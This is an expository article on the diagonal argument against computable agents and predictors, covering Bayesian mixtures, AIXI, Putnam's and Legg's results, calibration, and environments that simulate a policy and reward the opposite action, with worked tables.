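# The diagonal argument against computable agents: environments that simulate an agent and reward the opposite action

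## Agents, environments and computability

The diagonal argument against computable agents is a result in the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. A simple game illustrates most of the argument. A player repeatedly presses one of two buttons on a box, left or right, and chooses between them with a fixed program that uses no randomness. The box contains a copy of that program. Before each press, it runs the copy on the record of the game so far to find which button the program will choose, and it pays a coin only if the player presses the other one. The player therefore earns nothing, however long the game lasts and however good the program is at other games. A second player, whose program is the same except for a final instruction that swaps the buttons, earns a coin from the same box at every press. The box is also an ordinary program, not much longer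 than the player's own.

Some definitions are necessary before one can say what this does to a theory of ideal agents.

### The agent and its environment

At each time step, an agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy, π, maps each history to an action or to probabilities over actions. An environment gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the latest action; μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the dualistic model because the agent sits outside the environment and affects it only through actions. The model fits a chess program well but a robot less well, since the robot's computer is itself part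 of the world.

In the general theory, the environment can depend on the whole history, as the box in the puzzle does. Much of reinforcement learning instead assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what comes next.

The agent's aim is to collect reward, but a sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks later rewards. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards still to come after history h, the value of policy π in environment ν is

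V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where E is the expected value when π acts in ν. The factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8 the next reward carries a fifth of the total weight and the next eleven carry more than nine tenths. Two policies that act alike for eleven steps therefore differ in value by less than 0.09, whatever they do afterwards.

Suppose an environment has two actions, L and R. R gives reward 1 with probability 3/4, and L gives reward 1 with probability 1/2. Otherwise the reward is 0, and the past makes no difference. The policy "always R" has value 0.75 and "always L" has value 0.5. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history, so "always R" is optimal here. A policy is ε-optimal if its value stays within ε of the best possible. A policy that randomly chooses R with probability 0.9 and L with probability 0.1 at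 each step has value 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.725, so it is ε-optimal for every ε above 0.025.

Another environment with the same two buttons might reward a press only if it differs from the previous one. Neither button is always better in that environment, so the optimal policy alternates between them. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards are bounded and discounted, every environment has at least one optimal policy that never randomises. When two actions tie for the highest value, an optimal policy can choose either.

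### Learning with a Bayesian mixture

An agent that knew μ would only have to plan. An agent that does not know it can start from a list of candidate environments and give each a prior probability, its weight w(ν). The Bayesian mixture, ξ, is the average of the candidates by weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write it one step at a time. After history h and action a, the mixture's probability for percept e is

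ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

with the sum running over all candidates. Once e has arrived, each candidate's weight changes to its posterior value:

w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

A candidate gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one.

Suppose there are two candidates. In the "generous" environment R pays with probability 3/4, as above; in the "stingy" one R pays with probability 1/4. L pays with probability 1/2 in both. The agent begins with weight 0.1 on generous and 0.9 on stingy, presses R three times, and receives a reward each time:

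| Press of R | Mixture's probability of a reward, before the press | Weight of "generous", after the reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.75 / 0.30 = 0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 | 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.375 = 0.50 |
| Third | 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.50 = 0.75 |

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises value under the agent's own mixture, V(π, ξ, h), which does not guarantee that it does well in the true environment. In the example, let γ be 0.8 and let the agent start with the same weights. "Always L" is worth 0.5. Pressing R first brings an expected reward of 0.30. Even if that single press revealed the true environment, the later steps would be worth at most 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.525 on average, for a total of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.48. So the Bayes-optimal agent presses L. Because L is rewarded equally often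 in both candidate environments, the weights never change, and the agent presses L for ever. If the generous environment is the true one, the agent gets 0.5 where 0.75 was available, even though its policy is optimal under its own mixture. Leike describes the general pattern, in which such an agent learns the value of the policy it follows but need not learn the value of actions it never takes.

### Hypothesis classes and realizability

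The hypothesis class, M, is the set of environments to which an agent gives positive prior probability. The posterior formula multiplies each environment's old weight by a factor that depends on the evidence, so an environment outside M keeps probability zero whatever the agent observes.

Realizability is the condition that the true environment μ belongs to M. (Game theorists, for whom the environment contains other players, speak of a grain of truth.) Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume it, and the reason is one short inequality. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ) times the truth, so for any run of percepts

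ξ(run) ≥ w(μ) · μ(run)

The mixture always assigns the actual data at least a fixed fraction, w(μ), of the probability that the true environment μ assigns them. A forecaster's log loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to each percept that occurred. By the inequality, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the true environment by at most log₂(1/w(μ)). For a prior weight of 0.1, this bound is about 3.3 bits over all time steps combined.

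A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies that, under realizability, the mixture's forecasts of the entire future converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities along the policy that the agent follows. Meulemans and colleagues stress that this holds even in non-stationary environments, such as those that keep changing because they contain other learners. The value that the agent expects from its own policy therefore converges to the policy's true value.

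Without realizability, the loss bound still holds, but the other guarantees can fail. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves for predictors that the bound holds on every sequence and against every member of the class, whether or not that member is true. A mixture therefore never predicts much worse than its best candidate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems agents face as part of their own environment, lists posteriors that oscillate forever and badly calibrated probabilities among the possible failures. The two-button example can produce such oscillation. Suppose R actually pays exactly half the time, which neither candidate allows, and the agent keeps pressing it. Each reward triples the odds of generous against stingy, and each blank cuts them to a third. The odds then follow a random walk, and the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false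 hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

The obvious defence is to use a hypothesis class so large that it is unlikely to exclude the true environment. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concede that Bayesian agents typically function well only if their class contains the true environment, but they argue that this assumption is rather weak for a class as large as AIXI's. How large a class can be, and what kind of agent can use it, are questions about computability.

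### Three levels of computability

A function is computable if some program halts on every input and outputs the function's value. The policy "press whichever button has given a reward more often, and L in a tie" is computable because a program can count the rewards, compare the totals and stop. When the value is a real number, such as a probability, the program also takes a required precision as input and returns a fraction within that precision of the true value. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, reserve "estimable" for this second case, but most authors call both computable.

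A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to the function's value, though the program need not bound the error. An example is the probability that a given program halts when its input is a stream of coin tosses. To estimate it, one can run the program for k steps on every possible sequence of k tosses and record the share of runs that have halted. This share never falls as k grows, but a run that is still going may halt later or never, so in general nobody can tell how much further the share will rise. The most important example here is the prior introduced by Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction in the 1960s. It gives a string x the probability M(x) that a universal computer, fed with coin tosses, prints something that begins with x. Leike and Hutter list M as lower semicomputable but not computable.

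A function is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge to the answer, possibly with reversals on the way and at no known rate. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as approximation "to arbitrary but unknown precision". Predictions from Solomonoff's prior M are also limit computable. The probability that symbol a comes next after x is the ratio M(xa)/M(x). The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, but their ratio can move either way. For example, successive estimates of 0.1/0.2, 0.1/0.4 and 0.3/0.4 would give 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.75. Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. That answer is close to correct if the program has run long enough, but there is no general way to find out whether it has.

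Each level includes the one before it. Limit computability is the last level that an ordinary computer can approximate. Anything beyond it needs a device that answers questions no program can, such as whether an arbitrary program halts.

### Diagonalisation in its simplest form

One might hope to build the large hypothesis class by listing everything computable. An elementary argument, which Sterkenburg sets out for functions on the natural numbers, blocks the direct route. Call a function total if it has a value for every input. Suppose that a computable list f₀, f₁, f₂, … contains every total computable function, where "computable list" means that a single program takes i and x and returns fᵢ(x). Now define

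g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1

We can compute g(x) by running the list's program on the pair (x, x) and adding one. This always halts, so g is total and computable and should be on the list. But g differs from every fᵢ at input i, so it is not on the list, and the supposition is false.

If the list begins with the constant 7, the square x² and the double 2x, then g(0) = 7 + 1 = 8, g(1) = 1² + 1 = 2 and g(2) = 2·2 + 1 = 5, so g differs from all three. Adding g to the list doesn't help, because the longer list has its own diagonal function. There are no more computable functions than programs, and programs can be numbered. The obstacle is that no program can pick out exactly the programs that halt on every input.

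A list can be complete if it is allowed to include programs that fail to halt on some inputs. The construction of g then causes no contradiction, because if program i runs forever on input i, so does g, and the two need not differ. No algorithm can remove exactly the programs that sometimes fail to halt. Hilary Putnam used the same construction against computable predictors in 1963. In the two-button puzzle, rewarding only the button the agent does not press plays the role of "+ 1".

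### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for a mixture over all lower semicomputable environments. This class contains every computable environment, as well as programs that may at some point stop producing percepts, so that their probabilities can add up to less than 1. Including these programs makes a computable list of the whole class possible. Each environment ν receives a prior weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. After every history, AIXI takes an action that maximises value under the resulting mixture. This defines a family of agents rather than a single one, because program lengths depend on the choice of reference computer and the definition doesn't specify how to break ties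 between actions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of universal intelligence, defined as expected reward over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more. This is correct but, as *Embedded Agency* remarks of AIXI's maximal expected reward, it nearly restates the definition. AIXI is not computable.

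## Why no computable predictor learns every computable sequence

The diagonal argument is older than AIXI, and its first form involved only prediction. A predictor receives a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each new bit, gives the probability that it will be a 1. The forecasts have no effect on the sequence, which someone could have written out in full beforehand. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no single program can learn every pattern a program can produce, no matter how much data it receives.

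### Putnam's case against Carnap

Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to define by formal rules how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019), Putnam held any such definition to two conditions. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the probability of the pattern's next instance must eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there. Putnam reasoned that scientists would eventually detect any computable pattern, so a reconstruction of their reasoning must do so too. Second, the definition must provide a usable method: for any computable pattern that holds, and at any point in the data, one must be able to compute a number of further confirming instances that would be enough to raise the probability above 0.5. Later authors often replace this second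 condition with the stronger and simpler requirement that the probabilities be computable.

The modern proof that these conditions conflict starts with any computable predictor p. Run p on the empty record and choose a first bit to which p gives probability at most 0.5. At least one bit qualifies, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Run p on that one-bit record, choose the second bit in the same way, and continue forever. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, yet p never gives the next bit a probability above 0.5.

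If p's probabilities are real numbers that a program can compute only to a chosen precision, the program may be unable to tell 0.5 from a slightly larger value. The recipe can instead estimate the probabilities to within 0.01 and choose the bit that looks less likely. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.51, so it still fails to learn the sequence.

The log loss of p is at least one bit at every step, while a program that computes the sequence can predict it with zero loss. Suppose p is a computable Bayesian mixture that gives its own diagonal sequence weight w. By the inequality in the previous section, p assigns the first n bits a probability of at least w, but the construction keeps this probability at or below 2^(−n). Since w is at most 2^(−n) for every n, it must be zero.

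Putnam's example of a computable pattern was one in which the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that the only laws worth considering were those of "finite span", in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. This restriction would help, since a program can list all the deterministic laws of this kind and a computable predictor can learn every one of them. But it is hard to defend, because anyone with a long enough record could discover the prime-number pattern by hand, and Putnam argued that a theory of inductive reasoning ought to allow for that.

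Putnam was less convincing about the alternative, the hypothetico-deductive method, which he believed meets both conditions. In this method, people propose hypotheses and at each point accept the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If somebody proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method settles on it, because only finitely many false ones came earlier and the data eventually refute each of them. But no program can supply a stream of hypotheses that includes every computable sequence, for the same reason that no program can list the total computable functions. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour asked in 1994 why Putnam's favourite method should have access to such a source when Carnap's did not. Sterkenburg adds that Bayesian methods are in the same position, because for each computable pattern there is a computable Bayesian predictor that learns it, but no single one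 learns them all. The proof therefore counts against every fixed method that predicts from the data alone, as Putnam conceded in the 1963 paper.

### The sequence that inverts every prediction

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) removes probabilities from the argument and asks how complex a sequence must be to defeat a predictor. Legg defines a predictor as a program that accepts any finite string of bits, always halts, and outputs one bit as its guess at the next. It can learn to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, even if nobody knows when the last mistake has occurred. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

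The central lemma is that for every predictor p there is a computable sequence ω on which p guesses wrong at every step, with

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Here K is again the length in bits of the shortest program, and the constant c is the same for all predictors. To prove it, write p(x) for the guess after the string x, and set

x₁ = 1 − p(empty string)
x₂ = 1 − p(x₁)
x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂)

and so on. Each new bit requires only the earlier bits and one more run of p, which always halts, so a program can print the whole sequence. Every bit differs from the guess by construction. For the bound on complexity, take the shortest program for p and put it inside a loop that runs it on the bits so far, flips the answer and prints the result. The loop is identical for every p, and its length is c.

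A majority-vote predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. The table shows this predictor on the first eight bits of its inverting sequence. The last column is for a different predictor, Laplace's rule of succession, which after n bits predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability (number of 1s + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace's rule belongs to the family of methods that Carnap studied.

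| Step | Bits so far | Majority vote's guess | Next bit | Laplace's probability for that bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |
| 7 | 101010 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1010101 | 1 | 0 | 4/9 |

The resulting sequence alternates between 0 and 1. Majority vote gets all eight bits wrong and will get every later bit wrong too, although the rule "guess the opposite of the last bit" makes at most one mistake. Laplace's rule never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the bit that actually comes next, so the same sequence also serves as Putnam's sequence against it. The probabilities it assigns to the eight bits multiply to 1/630, a log loss of about 9.3 bits, compared with 8 bits for forecasting 1/2 every time.

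One can patch the majority predictor to guess the opposite of the last bit as long as the record has strictly alternated, and to use majority vote otherwise. The patched predictor handles alternation, but it still has an inverting sequence, which begins 11001010, and another patch would only produce a predictor with a different inverting sequence.

A computable predictor that outputs probabilities also fails on some computable sequence. As Legg notes, the program that generates the sequence can estimate the predictor's probabilities to any precision and print the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than random guessing.

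### How complex a good predictor must be

Any single computable sequence is easy to predict. A predictor can run the program that generates the sequence and output the next bit, so it is only a constant number of bits longer than that program. A very short predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, the program that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that is eventually all 0s, however complex the earlier bits are.

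These two facts might suggest that some short program learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Legg's main theorem rules this out. If p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, then

K(p) > n − c

The predictor p fails to learn its inverting sequence ω. Since p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, K(ω) must be greater than n. By the lemma, K(ω) is at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

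This bound is close to the best possible, because a predictor of not much more than n bits can learn every infinite sequence printed by a program of at most n bits. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print an infinite sequence. To guess bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. This point always comes, because h programs print forever. The predictor then picks one of those h programs whose first k bits match the data and guesses its next bit. Once k is large enough, the programs that print only finitely many bits have all stopped short of bit k + 1, and only programs that print the true sequence match the data, so every later guess is correct. Storing h takes at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 that is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the program.

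The predictor relies on the number h, and no program can compute h from n for every n. If one could, the predictor would only need to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, that would be far below Legg's lower bound.

Legg concludes that only very complex algorithms can be powerful predictors. This also holds for complexity measures that count computing time or memory, because flipping one bit takes almost no time or memory. Legg also argues that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits mathematical analysis of such predictors.

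"Very complex" is relative here, since a thousand bits is only 125 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text. The theorem is also about predictors that learn every sequence up to the bound, including those they will never meet. A short program can still do well on the sequences that actually turn up, some of which may be far more complex than the program. The predictor that stores h fails only on sequences with complexity above n. The sequence that defeats a large and capable predictor might never arise unless someone ran the predictor to produce it, unlike the alternating sequence that defeats majority vote, which could turn up anywhere.

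### Which sequences a program can learn

No program learns every computable sequence, but Jānis Bārzdiņš showed in 1972 exactly which sets of sequences a program can learn, a result Belot sets out in *Mechanical Turkeys*. A predictor that always halts can learn every sequence in a set if and only if the set is contained in a computable list of sequences, meaning a list that a single program can generate.

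To see why the list is necessary, take any predictor p and extend every finite string forever with p's own guesses. This gives a computable list that contains every sequence p learns, because after p's last mistake the sequence matches p's guesses. A list is also enough, because a predictor can guess according to the first listed sequence that agrees with the data. Adding every finite string followed by 0s to the list ensures that some sequence always agrees. Only finitely many false candidates come before the true sequence, and the data eventually rule out each one. Belot proves that the same limit applies to computable Bayesian predictors if learning means that the probability of the correct next bit tends to 1.

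The limit is less strict for a predictor that may sometimes run forever without answering. In 1975 Podnieks described one whose share of failures goes to zero on every computable sequence. After n bits, it runs roughly the first log₂ n programs in a fixed numbering side by side. As soon as one of them has reproduced all n bits and produced one more, the predictor guesses that bit. If program number N generates the sequence, the predictor may fail to answer until that program joins the search after 2^N bits, but from then on it always answers. Each wrong guess permanently eliminates the program that produced it, so the predictor can make only about 20 wrong guesses in the first million bits.

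Podnieks's predictor is consistent with Legg's lemma because it does not always answer. Suppose a program runs the predictor and prints the opposite bit each time. If the predictor always answered, the program would produce a computable sequence on which every prediction was wrong, which the bound on the predictor's errors makes impossible. So at some point the predictor must run forever, and the program, still waiting for its answer, prints no more bits.

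Even a predictor with this freedom cannot make only finitely many mistakes on every computable sequence. Suppose one could. Given any finite record, an adversary can run the predictor on every possible continuation in parallel until it guesses the next bit after one of them. This search always succeeds, because the record followed by endless 0s is a computable sequence, and the predictor must eventually make guesses on it to learn it. The adversary adds that continuation to the record, then the opposite of the guess, and repeats the search. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor makes infinitely many mistakes on it, which contradicts the assumption.

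### Forecasts that are not calibrated

Putnam's first condition requires the predictor to favour the right bit every time from some point on. Statisticians in the 1980s studied a milder standard, calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls a weather forecaster calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is close to 30%, and likewise for other values. He proved that Bayesian forecasters are calibrated with probability 1 under their own prior. He thought it "doubtful although not impossible" that some prior would be calibrated whatever the weather did.

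*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no prior, computable or not, can be calibrated in every environment. Suppose the true chance of rain depends on the forecast x. If x is at most 0.5, the chance is x + 0.5, and if x is higher, the chance is 1 − x. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on about 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. The chance of rain never equals the forecast, so no forecast that recurs indefinitely can match the frequency of rain on the days it is given.

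This does not require chance. Suppose that it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 0.5. This is Putnam's recipe, with rain for 1 and dry weather for 0, and if the forecaster is computable, so is the weather. Sterkenburg quotes the lesson of Dawid's comment on Oakes, *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, that "there is no universal algorithm" for induction. These results assume that the weather can depend on the forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Nature likewise wins the game when the forecaster may not randomise, but that result does not cover a forecaster who tosses coins hidden from Nature.

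*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) shows that any two series of forecasts that pass its calibration test on a given sequence must agree in the long run, so one could regard the values they agree on as the objective probabilities for that sequence. However, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails, even if the test only compares high forecasts with low ones. For those sequences, no computable forecasts can supply agreed values to regard as objective probabilities.

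Schervish's sequences defeat every computable forecaster, whereas Oakes's construction defeats a given forecaster and may leave another that does perfectly well on the result. A sequence that defeats all computable forecasters cannot itself be computable, because the program that printed it could forecast each bit with certainty and be right. Such sequences matter only if the world can produce them. Schervish saw no reason to rule this out, and remarked in a comment on Dawid's paper that Nature was not known to be "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

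### Reliable on computable data, or as good as any computable method

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter distinguishes two ideals of universal prediction. A universally reliable predictor converges to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable source. A universally optimal predictor does about as well as any computable predictor on every sequence, whatever its source.

Reliability in this sense can extend to uncomputable sequences. A record of fair coin tosses is almost certainly not computable, but its source is, since each toss has probability 1/2. The guarantee does not cover a sequence whose bit i is 1 exactly when program i halts. Calling a reliable predictor universal therefore requires assuming that nature never produces such a sequence, and Schervish's objection applies directly.

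The case for optimality assumes only that any prediction method people and their machines can carry out is computable. It resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which argued that induction would succeed if any method did. A version of this claim holds for log loss. By the bound in the previous section, a mixture of all computable predictors never falls behind any one of them in log loss by more than a fixed amount, even on the halting sequence. The literal version, in which the optimal predictor converges on every sequence where some computable predictor does, is too strong.

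A computable predictor fails both standards on its diagonal sequence. The sequence is computable, so a reliable predictor would converge on it, but this one does not. The predictor also isn't optimal, because its loss grows by at least one bit per step, while a program that prints the sequence has no loss. The mixture of all computable predictors meets both standards but is not computable. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) describes the same problem in machine learning, where Bayesian learners with universal hypothesis classes can learn any computable data but nobody can implement them.

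The mixture's incomputability weakens the claim that it is optimal more than the claim that it is reliable. The idea of a predictor that is reliable on all computable data but that no machine can run is coherent. But the argument for optimality assumes that the available methods are the computable ones, so the mixture is not among them.

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin weakened the computability requirement so that a class of predictors could contain its own best member, and AIXI inherits this weaker requirement. In a 2019 paper, Sterkenburg asks whether this makes a universal learning machine possible and concludes that "Putnam's argument stands". Weakening the requirement further to limit computability doesn't help, because for every limit-computable predictor there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg considers a more modest defence, that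 Solomonoff's predictor is at least the best compromise between power and computability. Sterkenburg replies that it could equally be called a failure on both counts, and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Every computable learner gives up success on some kinds of data to succeed on others, so Sterkenburg advises finding out which kinds a given learner favours.

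## Building the environment that runs the agent and rewards the opposite action

The trick behind Legg's inverting sequence also works against an agent that acts. An environment can run the agent's policy and reward only a different action, as the two-button box did. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use such an environment to prove that no deterministic computable policy learns to act well in every computable environment. They credit the idea to Legg and say the proof contains nothing really new.

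An environment's later percepts can depend on the agent's earlier actions, so the construction has to specify what happens after every possible history, including histories that the simulated agent would never produce.

### The program and the proof

Suppose that π is a deterministic policy for two actions, 0 and 1, and that a program computes it and always halts. The diagonal environment μ_π stores a copy of that program and does the following:

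```
h ← empty history
repeat for ever:
    b ← π(h)                      (run the stored program on h)
    receive the agent's action a
    if a ≠ b then r ← 1, otherwise r ← 0
    send the reward r
    add a and r to the end of h
```

The agent observes only its rewards. The environment could just as well run π after the action arrives, because π's output depends only on h, which contains only the past.

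μ_π is computable. Given any history h and action a, the program runs π on h, which halts by assumption, compares two actions and outputs a reward. In terms of the definition of an environment, it gives probability 1 to that reward and 0 to any other.

π has value 0 in μ_π. After any history h, π takes the action π(h). The environment has computed the same action, so the reward is 0. The history is now one step longer, and the same argument applies to it, so every later reward is 0 too. This remains true if somebody else makes the first ten presses and only then hands over to π, because the environment runs π on the actual record, whoever produced it.

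The opposite policy computes π(h) and takes the other action. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1, the highest possible. It is computable, since its program is π's program with a swap at the end. If there are more than two actions, the opposite policy can take any action except π(h), such as the next one on the list, and the proof is otherwise the same.

Lattimore and Hutter test policies for weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the gap between the best possible value and the policy's value, averaged over all steps so far, shrinks to zero. A policy can meet this standard and still make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. In μ_π the gap is 1 at every step for any discount factor, so the average is always 1 and π fails.

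### If π does not always halt

The proof requires π to halt on every history, including those it never meets itself. Consider a policy that presses 0 until it receives a reward, and whose program runs forever on any history that contains one. In its own diagonal environment, this policy always presses 0, earns nothing and never gets stuck. The opposite policy presses 1 at the first step and receives a reward. The environment then runs π on a history that contains a reward, so the computation never finishes and the environment sends nothing more. The opposite policy gets stuck on the same computation. If missing rewards count as 0, its value is only 1 − γ, or 0.2 when γ is 0.8.

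A time limit makes such an environment computable again. For example, the environment could stop π after a million steps and treat a missing answer as 0. It would still give no reward to a policy that always answers within the limit, but it would reward a slower policy that eventually presses 1. No single limit works for every policy. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the construction generally fails for an incomputable policy, because the resulting environment is also incomputable.

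### A greedy learner in its own diagonal environment

Take a simple learner that applies Laplace's rule to each button, estimating its chance of paying as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), where a trial is a press of that button and a success is a press that paid. It presses the button with the higher estimate, and button 0 in a tie. It copes well with easy problems. If button 1 always pays and button 0 never does, the learner loses the first step and presses button 1 ever after. In the diagonal environment built from its own program, it does this:

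| Step | Estimate for 0 | Estimate for 1 | Learner presses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0 |

Each failure lowers the estimate for the button just pressed, so the learner switches to the other button, which also fails. After n presses of each button, both estimates are 1/(n + 2), and the learner keeps alternating and earning nothing.

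The learner's estimates fit its data, since neither button has ever produced a reward. But along this history, button 1 would have produced a reward at every odd step and button 0 at every even step. The learner presses each button only at the steps when that button produces no reward, so more data of the same kind can't correct the estimates.

Always pressing 0 and following the opposite policy both do better in the same environment, which still contains the greedy learner's program. The stored program computes the estimates in the next table from each policy's own history.

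| Step | "Always 0": estimates for 0 and 1 | Stored program's choice | Reward for pressing 0 | Opposite policy: estimates for 0 and 1 | Stored program's choice | Reward for pressing the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3, 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/5, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3, 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
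| 5 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 3/4, 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3/7, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4, 4/5 | 1 | 1 |

"Always 0" ignores its rewards and still collects one at every second step. Its value is γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.44 when γ is 0.8. The opposite policy presses 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and earns every reward. A two-line program that alternates, starting with 1, would do the same without running the learner.

### One fixed program, or whichever agent arrives

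These results depend on μ_π containing the same program, π, whichever agent is acting in it. *Embedded Agency* describes a decision problem as a universe with a hole where one can put different agents. In μ_π, replacing the agent in the hole does not replace the copy of π in the rest of the universe.

An environment could also examine whichever agent it is given. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an "extended" environment as one that takes the agent itself as an input, along with the history and the latest action, so it can calculate what that agent would do in any situation. In the paper's software, the environment receives a template for building fresh copies of the agent and trains a copy alongside the real agent. The method works if copies with the same training always act alike.

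μ_π is an ordinary environment. Its extended counterpart would pay 1 only if the action differed from the one that the arriving agent's own program chooses on the current history. But a deterministic agent's action always is the one that its program chooses, so the reward is always 0. The greedy learner, "always 0" and the opposite policy would all earn nothing, and none of them could distinguish this environment from a box that never pays anybody. There is no better deterministic policy for them to learn. In μ_π, by contrast, a computable policy earns the full reward and π misses all of it, which is why the argument uses the fixed version.

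*Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone trying to map the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and build so as to make it wrong, so no one can draw a correct map. A similar problem in decision theory is Death in Damascus. A man who learns that Death is coming for him can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the man will be in. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a learning problem in which survival is worth 10. Choosing either city with certainty earns 0, so the man can expect to gain something only if he randomises.

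In practice, an environment may change from one kind to the other. Bell and colleagues mention reports that drivers bully cautious self-driving cars, and suggest that drivers who know a car rarely takes risks may cut in front of it. If the manufacturer replaces the software overnight with a less cautious version, drivers will still behave the next morning as if they faced the old program, just as μ_π treats every agent as if it were π. Over the following weeks they learn how the new version drives, and the traffic comes to resemble an extended environment.

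### Length and running time

As in Legg's lemma, the code around the stored program adds only a constant number of bits:

K(μ_π) ≤ K(π) + c

A similar bound holds in the other direction, because anyone with a program for μ_π can recover π from it. Submitting a history h with action 0 reveals π's action on h: a reward of 0 means that π chooses 0, and a reward of 1 means that π chooses 1. A policy and its diagonal environment are therefore equally complex, meaning that the lengths of their shortest programs differ by at most a constant.

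The same reasoning applies to running time. At each step, μ_π runs π once and compares two actions, which takes slightly longer than running π alone. No program for μ_π could be much faster than the fastest program for π, because a single query to the program for μ_π reveals π's action.

The agent π can't choose its action by first running μ_π to the end on the current history. μ_π would run π on the same history, which would run μ_π again, and so on without end, but π always halts. At most, π can run part of the simulation and guess the rest.

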